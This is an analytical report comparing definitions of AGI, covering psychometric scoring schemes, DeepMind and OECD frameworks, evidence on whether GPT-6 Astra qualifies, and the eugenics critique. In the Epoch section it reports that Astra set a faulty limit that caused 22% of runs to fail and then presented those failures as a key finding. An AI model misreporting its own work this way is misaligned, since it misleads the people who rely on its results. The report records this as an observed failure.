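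Their sample would be less suitable for the Levels of AGI because it would represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, not people who are skilled at each task. But the same people could do all the tasks, which makes the norms much easier to collect. Researchers could also find out how many people a system beats on all the tasks, which can be very different from how many it beats on any single task. If ten abilities were independent, a system at the median on all ten would beat half the sample on each one, but only about one person in 1,000 would be below it on all ten.

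Morris, Allan Dafoe and Legg helped write both the Levels of AGI and the 2026 proposal, but the two kinds of percentile aren't interchangeable. A system at the 95th percentile of high school graduates in legal knowledge might be no better than an average lawyer, or worse. DeepMind would have to test lawyers separately before giving that system a level for law.

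## What do definitions built on psychometrics look like?

Some researchers have borrowed much more from psychology than the word "percentile". They include the team behind a 2025 definition of AGI, a newer group at DeepMind, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that runs an international test of adults' skills. None of them seems to have published results for both AI systems and a proper sample of people on the same full set of tests, but they have come much closer to doing so than the Levels of AGI did.

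### An AGI score from a theory of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which also helped build the Remote Labor Index. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They chose which abilities to include using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow. One of the authors, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory.

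CHC theory classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists based it on about a century of factor analysis, which groups tests that the same people tend to do well on. For example, people who know a lot of words usually also know a lot of general facts, so a single ability, comprehension-knowledge, can account for both. The bottom of the theory's three layers contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span. These belong to broad abilities in the middle layer, such as short-term memory. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others.

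One of McGrew's lists has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones, such as smell, touch and coordination, because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors or limbs. They arranged the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
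|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an invented person's hobby two days later | 0 | 0 |
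| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after somebody rotates it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Both models got zero for storing new memories. The tests for this take place in a new session, so a model can't pass by rereading the earlier conversation.

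These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several better models.

### Mostly pass marks, with few norms

The list of abilities comes from psychometrics, but most of the scores are criterion-referenced, meaning they compare a system with a fixed standard rather than with how a group of people scored. A system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, in two subjects. It also has to make fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions.

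The clearest exception is Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues give a system no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, half the points from there up to the 90th, and full points at the 90th or above. DeepMind uses the same two percentiles for "Competent" and "Expert". But the puzzles are worth only 4 of the 100 points. Another 6 points are for fluency, and for most of these a system has to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. One fluency task is to list uses of a pencil in a minute, but the instructions don't give the number such an adult can list.

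*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for naming a precise comparison group and using population norms. That rating seems too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, which is different from having a college degree. An excellent lawyer who had forgotten calculus or couldn't keep a musical beat would score below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for two AI models but not for any sample of adults, so it is unclear what well-educated people would score on average, or whether any would get 100.

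The reliability of the scores is also hard to judge. The test consists mostly of task descriptions and examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different scores, and a psychometrician would want to know how much the scores vary between graders.

### Why equal weights?

In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the same correlation holds for AI systems. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

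But the effect of equal weights depends on how researchers divide the abilities, just as a count of tasks depends on how O\*NET divides jobs. McGrew's list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 about 28% instead of 27%.

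The choice of average can matter much more. A very serious weakness in one mental ability usually impairs a person's life in general, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) extends this principle to AI. It combines the ten scores using averages with different exponents:

$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the available points that a system gets for ability $i$. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ gets smaller, the weakest abilities count for more. Applied to the scores above, the formula gives:

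| Exponent $p$ | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% |

Both models score zero in the last row because neither could store new memories. That is a harsh score for a system that was already useful to hundreds of millions of people. But the ordinary average would give 90% to a system that was perfect at everything else and forgot each conversation as soon as it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

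The weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, as long as every ability has some weight, because a system needs full marks on everything. They only affect how far from AGI a failing system appears to be. Under OpenAI's charter, however, the weights can decide whether a system counts as AGI.

### Does a theory about people apply to machines?

A more fundamental objection is that factor analysis finds abilities from differences between people. If everyone could remember exactly seven digits, they would all still use memory span, but it would never show up as a separate ability because it couldn't explain why some people do better than others. Machines can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can nearly always remember what she did yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing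 memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use the theory as a checklist. Well-educated adults have these abilities, so an AI system that matches them must have the abilities too, even if they are related differently inside the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat Raven's matrices as a measure of one kind of reasoning, although psychologists often use the puzzles to estimate general intelligence. The reply is fairly good, because a driving examiner can check whether a self-driving car brakes, steers and parks well without assuming that it learned these skills the way people do.

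The checklist could still have gaps. Psychologists had little reason to test for things that nearly everyone can do, because such tests wouldn't separate one person from another. Hendrycks and colleagues filled in some of these gaps. They give four points for not making up facts, which they don't match to any narrow ability in the theory. They also give points for generating pictures and videos, though they admit that this isn't closely equivalent to anything people do in their heads.

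These additions probably make the test better for AI systems, but they don't have a century of research behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed for other reasons, from later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests and decide who passes. Evidence for the theory doesn't show that those choices were right.

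Researchers could look for the structure of machine abilities directly by giving many AI systems the same tests and running a factor analysis on the results. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that found AI systems' capabilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in training. Comparing systems trained with different amounts of computing power is a bit like comparing children aged 5 to 15. The older children would do better on nearly everything, which wouldn't settle whether memory and reasoning are separate abilities.

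### No money and no jobs

The definition deliberately leaves out economics, although one of its 33 authors, Erik Brynjolfsson, is an economist. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the reported $100 billion definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can make billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is much closer to the charter's definition than their definition of AGI is.

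The charter also requires autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system would qualify if it could do everything on the test but only when somebody prompted it. Their test does include planning, but planning is worth only one point.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

DeepMind's 2026 plan also has ten headings, called "faculties". Burnell and colleagues drew them from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and research on patients, rather than from CHC theory. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

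| DeepMind's faculty | What it covers | Closest match in *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, speech and image generation |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | No separate ability |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
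| Memory | Keeping information over time | General knowledge, long-term memory |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits and noticing errors | Only the points for not making up facts |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-control and switching between tasks | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles in a particular field | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
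| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding appropriately | Theory of mind |

The definitions differ most on metacognition and social cognition, which make up a fifth of DeepMind's list but get very few points from Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier definition gives speed 10 points, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would measure it separately because a system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection.

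The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off internet search for most of their tests of knowledge and memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They recognize that if a system can look up the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory, so they would decide test by test whether to allow tools.

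### Does DeepMind now have its sample?

"Levels of AGI" had no human sample, and the new plan by Burnell and colleagues describes how to get one. They chose adults with at least a high school education because they wanted to include a wide range of people but also measure knowledge and skills that usually develop through schooling. The sample should be demographically representative, but they don't say how large it should be.

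Each faculty would have several private tests in different formats, so a system couldn't do well just by being good at multiple choice. Burnell and colleagues would then combine the results into ten scores. They could add up the scores for each faculty's tasks, but they suggest that item response theory might work better. This standard psychometric method estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a correct answer to a hard question can count for more than one to an easy question.

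The sample is only planned so far. The paper's three profiles and the people they are compared with are all hypothetical. Even a real sample of this kind wouldn't supply the percentiles of skilled adults that the Levels of AGI require.

The plan doesn't say which profile would make a system AGI, either. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

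The lack of good tests is another obstacle. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Alongside their plan, they launched a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to design tests for these four faculties and for executive functions. DeepMind has since awarded prizes. The blogger zxsimon, who won the executive functions track with a partner, describes their benchmark in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. But DeepMind doesn't appear to have published any human baselines or a profile of any real AI system yet.

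### The OECD's comparison with real adults

The OECD already had representative samples of adults from many countries, because its Survey of Adult Skills tests their literacy and numeracy. The survey has always had an economic purpose. The OECD's *The relevance of information processing skills in rapidly changing societies* mentions a 1992 warning that low literacy was a serious threat to economic performance. When the survey began, machines were already taking over repetitive tasks, and people with strong cognitive skills seemed to have better job prospects.

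In 2016, the OECD asked experts whether AI could answer the survey's questions. They judged that it would do about as well as adults at Level 2, which is in the lower part of a scale that goes up to Level 5. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* repeated the exercise with experts' judgments from 2021. The OECD set those judgments beside the results of real adults:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Literacy | Numeracy |
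|---|---|---|
| AI, according to most of the experts | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Adults at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

AI was between Levels 3 and 4 in literacy and between Levels 2 and 3 in numeracy. The OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. Unlike DeepMind's 90th percentile, this figure compares AI with people who took a test.

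The AI side of the comparison is weaker because no AI system took the test. The experts read the questions and judged whether AI could answer them. On numeracy, an average of only 62% of the experts sided with the majority, where 50% would be an even split. On literacy the average was 78%, but a fifth of the answers were "maybe" or "don't know". The judgments also predate ChatGPT, so they are of little use for assessing current systems. It would be easy to test a current model on the questions directly.

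### The OECD's capability indicators

Literacy and numeracy cover only part of what people do at work. In June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, developed over five years with help from more than 50 experts. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities. Six are mainly about thinking and communicating: creativity; language; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three are vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The last two make the OECD's list more physical than either of the other two lists.

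Each scale has five levels, which the OECD describes as leading up to full human equivalence. The levels describe what AI systems can do accurately and consistently. Unlike percentiles, they don't show what share of adults an AI system would outperform.

The OECD based its scales on human abilities partly because these change little over time, so the scales should stay useful as AI improves. This is reasonable despite the Flynn effect (the rise in average IQ scores across generations), which is very slow compared with recent progress in AI.

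The indicators are also meant to help governments plan for changes in work and education. OECD's *From PISA to AI* argues that policymakers lacked a systematic measure of AI that they could understand and use. One possible source of evidence is Anthropic's index of how people use its model Claude, which links conversations to O\*NET tasks. But the OECD points out that the index covers only work people do in a chat window, and the OECD is more interested in the full range of abilities that occupations require.

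### How much each project borrowed

The four signs of borrowing separate these projects quite clearly from the company definitions. The table covers only borrowing from psychometrics and related psychology:

| | Documented link | Shared concept | Shared method | Inherited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter and the profit condition | None known | None | None | None |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Some psychology, but nothing on norms | Percentiles | None | None |
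| *A Definition of AGI* | CHC theory, with McGrew as an author | Broad and narrow abilities | Adapted tests, but no human sample for the whole set | A little, mainly for Raven's matrices |
| DeepMind's 2026 plan | Extensive citations | Mental faculties and percentiles | Planned | None yet |
| OECD's survey comparison | The OECD runs the test | Levels of proficiency | Used for the adults, but not for AI | Results of real adults |
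| OECD's AI indicators | Human psychology | Human abilities | Levels written with experts | No norm group |

The projects that borrowed more from psychometrics are also easier to criticize in detail. A critic who dislikes equal weights can recalculate GPT-5's score, and one who distrusts the OECD's numeracy estimate can point to how often the experts disagreed. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging" without any scores that a critic could recalculate.

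## Did GPT-6 Astra meet any of the definitions?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, trained in the company's largest run so far. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters that day that he thought the company had reached AGI. Whether he was right depends on the definition, and for some definitions nobody has enough facts to tell.

### What Brockman and Altman said

Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there." He hedged more in other answers. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he says AGI came in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment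 he had once predicted.

A reporter also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

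Brockman gave a personal opinion and didn't make a formal declaration when he had the chance. Some reports blurred this distinction. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the claim to the company. Bauschard (2026) is more careful in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* He points out that OpenAI made no official declaration, and he reads Brockman's remarks as a historical claim about when an era began, which is different from measuring a system and finding that it passed.

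OpenAI's publications support Bauschard's reading. In the main text of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model but didn't call it AGI. Five days later, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote about what Astra meant for the business without using the term (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). If OpenAI had wanted to declare AGI, it would probably have done so in one of these publications.

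Still, Brockman was speaking as OpenAI's president at OpenAI's own event, and the company got the headlines either way. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the launch came ahead of a planned stock market listing. The listing gives OpenAI a reason to like the phrase "AGI era", but doesn't show that Brockman was insincere.

Altman had been much harsher about the term two days earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, which came out on 1 September according to Sources' *Trailer*. Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025) describes him as eager to call AGI imminent at the start of 2025 but dismissive of the term by August that year.

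The two men don't contradict each other, because someone can think a term is useless and still think a system fits it. According to Siegler, Altman also suggested that people might look back on this moment as the arrival of AGI. But it is a little awkward for the company that its president used the term to launch a product on Thursday, after its chief executive had called it a marketing term on Tuesday.

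### "Generally smarter than humans"

The Next Web explains Brockman's claim using OpenAI's newer definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this means, what the systems have to be smarter at, and which tools they may use. OpenAI hasn't said, so it would be hard to prove Brockman wrong if he believes that Astra meets the definition.

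Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either, so her argument better supports calling the question undecidable than answering "no".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such failures would only disprove the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. A system could fail at tasks an eight-year-old can do and still be better than people at most paid work.

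### The case that Astra meets the charter's definition

The charter asks only for superiority at "most" economically valuable work. (Forlini's article says "all", which is a much harder standard.)

Supporters of the claim can point first to Astra's skill with ordinary software. Earlier chatbots could explain how to fill in a tax return, but Astra can open the program and draft the return. OpenAI also lists laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and updating customer records. Brockman said it could get through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed". A large part of office work is done in software, so this skill is much more relevant to the charter than another high score in mathematics. Bauschard writes that a system which can operate programs and recover from its own errors starts to look like a worker.

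Some people who tried the model were also very impressed. Writers at Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access and gave Astra every practical task they could think of. They concluded that it belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", although Nvidia is a major OpenAI partner and sells the chips AI companies need.

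Astra also copes with unfamiliar situations, and language models' inability to do so was long a standard objection to calling them general. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well systems work out environments they haven't seen before, OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8%. Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup and 66% with the standard one. Critics can fairly prefer the lower figure, though Bauschard notes that people also rely on notebooks and calculators, so it isn't obvious that an AI system should have to work without its usual aids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

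### The case against

OpenAI's launch tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they don't show whether it can "outperform humans." For example, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and its predecessor scored 18.1%. That is a big improvement, but a competent office worker might score far higher or far lower than Astra.

GDPval compares models with professionals, but OpenAI left it out of Astra's launch materials. TechRepublic treats this as one reason to doubt how much Astra proves about AGI. However, OpenAI may have omitted GDPval because GPT-5.5 had already scored so well that the company thought the test had little left to measure.

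The most relevant evidence from outside the company comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers tested whether AI could do their own jobs. In October, they gave six models 11 tasks from their normal work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They then graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

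GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor would worry more about this false finding than about the low limit, which a careless graduate student might also have set.

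Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

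This test provides only limited evidence. Epoch is one small employer, and its 11 tasks are a tiny sample of the economy. A human employee might not score 100% on the first try either, so the comparison with people depends on how Epoch's own staff would do. Leaving out tasks that models can already do also lowers their scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that step. With that task included, Fable 5.1 would have passed perhaps one task in twelve.

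But Epoch's work should suit AI models rather well, because people do it at a computer and much of it is writing, coding and data analysis. If Astra can't do this work to an employer's standard, it is unlikely to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Physical work makes the definition even harder to meet. If nursing, cooking, driving and other physical work made up 40% of economically valuable work, Astra would have to outperform people at five sixths of the rest to reach half of the total.

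Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, ran a test similar to Brockman's 2018 example of starting companies. He used Claude Fable 5.2, not Astra, and asked it to launch a business that would make $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues.

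Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that he would have been impressed by this work from a team of business students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment before the business had any customers, partly because he worried that they would pay for something poor. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. The test therefore shows that a model can plan a plausible company, but not that it can run one better than people do.

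Astra probably doesn't meet the charter's definition. There is little evidence either way, but the definition requires outperforming humans at most work, and models fell short even at desk work in the best outside test so far.

### Could employment figures settle it?

The charter defines AGI by what systems can do, so employment figures, which record what employers have done, are a poor test of whether Astra met the definition. A system that outperforms people at most paid work ought to have some effect on who gets paid, but Astra was available only to a limited set of organizations on the day of its launch. Even if it had been better than people at every desk job, the employment figures for that autumn would have looked much the same.

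Job losses don't necessarily mean that an AI system does better work than the people it replaced. An insurer might replace its claims clerks with a system that makes more errors but costs a twentieth as much. Companies may also lay people off because they expect AI to improve, or blame AI for layoffs caused by poor business because that explanation makes them look better.

Figures on pay and hours for particular tasks would be more useful than the unemployment rate, but only if tracked over several years. If AI systems were better than people at most office work, cheap to run and legal to use, employers should eventually stop paying people to do it. If employers were still paying just as many people to do that work ten years later, the claim that AI was better at it would start to look doubtful.

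Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest that a person still has to check and repair work that is 65% right, so the savings are small until a model can do a whole task well enough. If they are right, the slow effects are evidence that the models aren't good enough yet. But the statistics would look much the same if an excellent system were being adopted slowly, and only direct tests of the work can distinguish between these explanations.

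OpenAI has published one figure about its own labor. Friar reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday by a person. The figure measures time spent, not results, so it doesn't show that AI did three quarters of the research. An agent, like a researcher, can work all day on an idea that turns out to be useless. Friar adds that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

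### Has Astra met the profit condition?

The condition no longer affects the contract. Whether Astra would have met it depends on whether the condition required OpenAI to earn about $100 billion or only to have systems capable of generating that much.

OpenAI almost certainly hasn't earned that much, since in late 2024 it didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Friar wrote in September that OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses, but the article gives no revenue or profit figures.

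Those numbers make the second version look less far-fetched. A profit of $100 billion is about $100 for each weekly user, or $20 a year for five years. If it all came from the business customers, it would be $40,000 each. An optimistic board could plausibly forecast a profit of that size.

A pessimist could reply that Astra had strong competitors from its first day, which would limit what OpenAI could charge. In OpenAI's own launch table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on a general index by Artificial Analysis, and Astra scored 61.2. Astra also had little time to earn money as the newest version, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. If each version counted as a separate system, GPT-6 Astra would have needed to make around $10 billion a week during that time.

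Astra's share of the profits is also unclear. Friar explains that one investment in research supports many products, including ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the applications that other companies build. Somebody would have to divide the revenue among OpenAI's models and decide how much of the training cost to subtract. The companies haven't published the contract's method, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra was "able to generate" $100 billion.

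### Which level would Astra get?

Morris and colleagues gave their last rating, "Emerging", a year before Astra's release. Astra clearly meets that level, so the question is whether it is also "Competent", meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult.

Astra is far above that level at some tasks. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for over a decade, until mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Very few mathematicians could have improved on her result. But number theory would be only one of many tasks in a general rating.

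Testers have compared recent models with skilled people in a few fields. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, and that the best public models complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The 27-hour figure can't be turned into a percentile because it doesn't show how many skilled people would have failed at the same tasks.

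Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which is good evidence that it can learn new things, as DeepMind's Levels of AGI require. But the result is hard to place on DeepMind's scale, which compares systems with adults who already have the relevant skill, because the people in the baseline had never seen the games before.

Mollick's definition of AGI is close to DeepMind's Competent level. It requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and he admits that this leaves out most jobs. His verdict on Fable 5.2 is "almost". He asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained,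 but it didn't detect any of them by itself.

Astra had the same problem at Epoch, when it mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. Noticing one's own errors is a metacognitive skill. If a rating required such skills, this weakness alone might keep current models below Competent.

A proper rating would need the scores of skilled adults on a broad set of non-physical tasks, Astra's scores on the same tasks, and a decision about how many tasks count as "most". Astra might then rate as Competent. It is very unlikely to be Exceptional, because a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults should have had no trouble with most of Epoch's tasks.

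| Standard | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | Probably not met | How Astra compares with professionals across most kinds of paid work |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Undecidable | Which humans, and smarter at what |
| $100 billion in profit earned | Not met | OpenAI's current accounts, though they are unlikely to change the verdict |
| Able to generate $100 billion | Undecidable | The contract's method for forecasting profits |
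| Level 1, Emerging | Met | None |
| Level 2, Competent | Undecidable | Skilled adults' scores on the same tasks, and a rule for "most" |
| Level 4, Exceptional | Almost certainly not met | The same scores and rule |

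## Do critiques of intelligence testing reach these definitions?

Some critics think nobody should try to build AGI, partly because they trace the goal to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who was "fit". If the critics are right, a definition of AGI might repeat the faults of those tests even if it doesn't mention IQ.

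Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the best-known version of this argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. In the abstract, they trace much of the motivation for AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

### The argument, premise by premise

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the argument, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists the evidence that Gebru and Torres cite. The argument has roughly five steps:

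1. Nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because it has no defined use. Engineers can check whether a program for spotting crop disease does its job, but a machine for everything has no particular job. Gebru and Torres cite Galactica, a Meta model for scientific work, whose public demo lasted three days before Meta withdrew it for producing authoritative-sounding nonsense. They then ask why so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal.
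2. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
3. Modern transhumanism is closely connected to six other movements, including effective altruism, which tries to do the most good using evidence, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres call the seven "TESCREAL", after their initials, and point to members and funders they have in common.
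4. Old attitudes to intelligence survive in these movements. In 1996, people on a transhumanist mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among the threats to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism later tested a scoring system that took points off people with an IQ of 100.
5. People from these movements named AGI and paid for much of the early work. Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI, wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, a funder of effective altruist projects, gave OpenAI $30 million.

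Gebru and Torres conclude that eugenic ideals drive the race to build AGI, although they accept that many people working on it don't hold those ideals. Gebru was surprised by how explicit the connection was. At a 2023 event, she called it "a direct link to eugenics" and not "this roundabout kind of subtle thing", according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

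The second step and the funding in the fifth are well documented, but the third step is more doubtful. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan still finds the label useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. People there who disagree bitterly about AI often share unusual assumptions, such as that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars.

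The evidence in the fourth step is disturbing, but it concerns what some people in these movements thought about other people. It doesn't show that those opinions affected how anyone designed or defined an AI system.

The interest in AGI also has more ordinary explanations. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term appealed to researchers who were frustrated with single-purpose programs like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the field's original goal. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI later made the term central to their marketing. A company that expects to make a lot of money from AGI doesn't need eugenics as a motive. These explanations are compatible with Gebru and Torres's, which is meant to explain only "much" of the goal, but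 they make it harder to tell how much of the goal it explains.

The name "AGI" has a mundane origin. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Goertzel's recollection that he and his co-editor were struggling to title their book in 2002, emailed some colleagues, and liked Legg's suggestion. According to Globaia, however, contributors to the book noted that "general intelligence" was close to taboo, partly because of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ that caused a furious argument over race.

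### What Gebru and Torres say about the definitions

Gebru and Torres say very little about the companies' definitions. They quote the definition in OpenAI's charter as one of four conflicting definitions of AGI, to show that the people building it don't agree on what they are building. Another of the four requires software with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Gebru and Torres also discuss DeepMind's founders and funders, but neither Jaiswal nor Globaia reports any discussion of the Levels of AGI. The profit condition became public only after the article came out.

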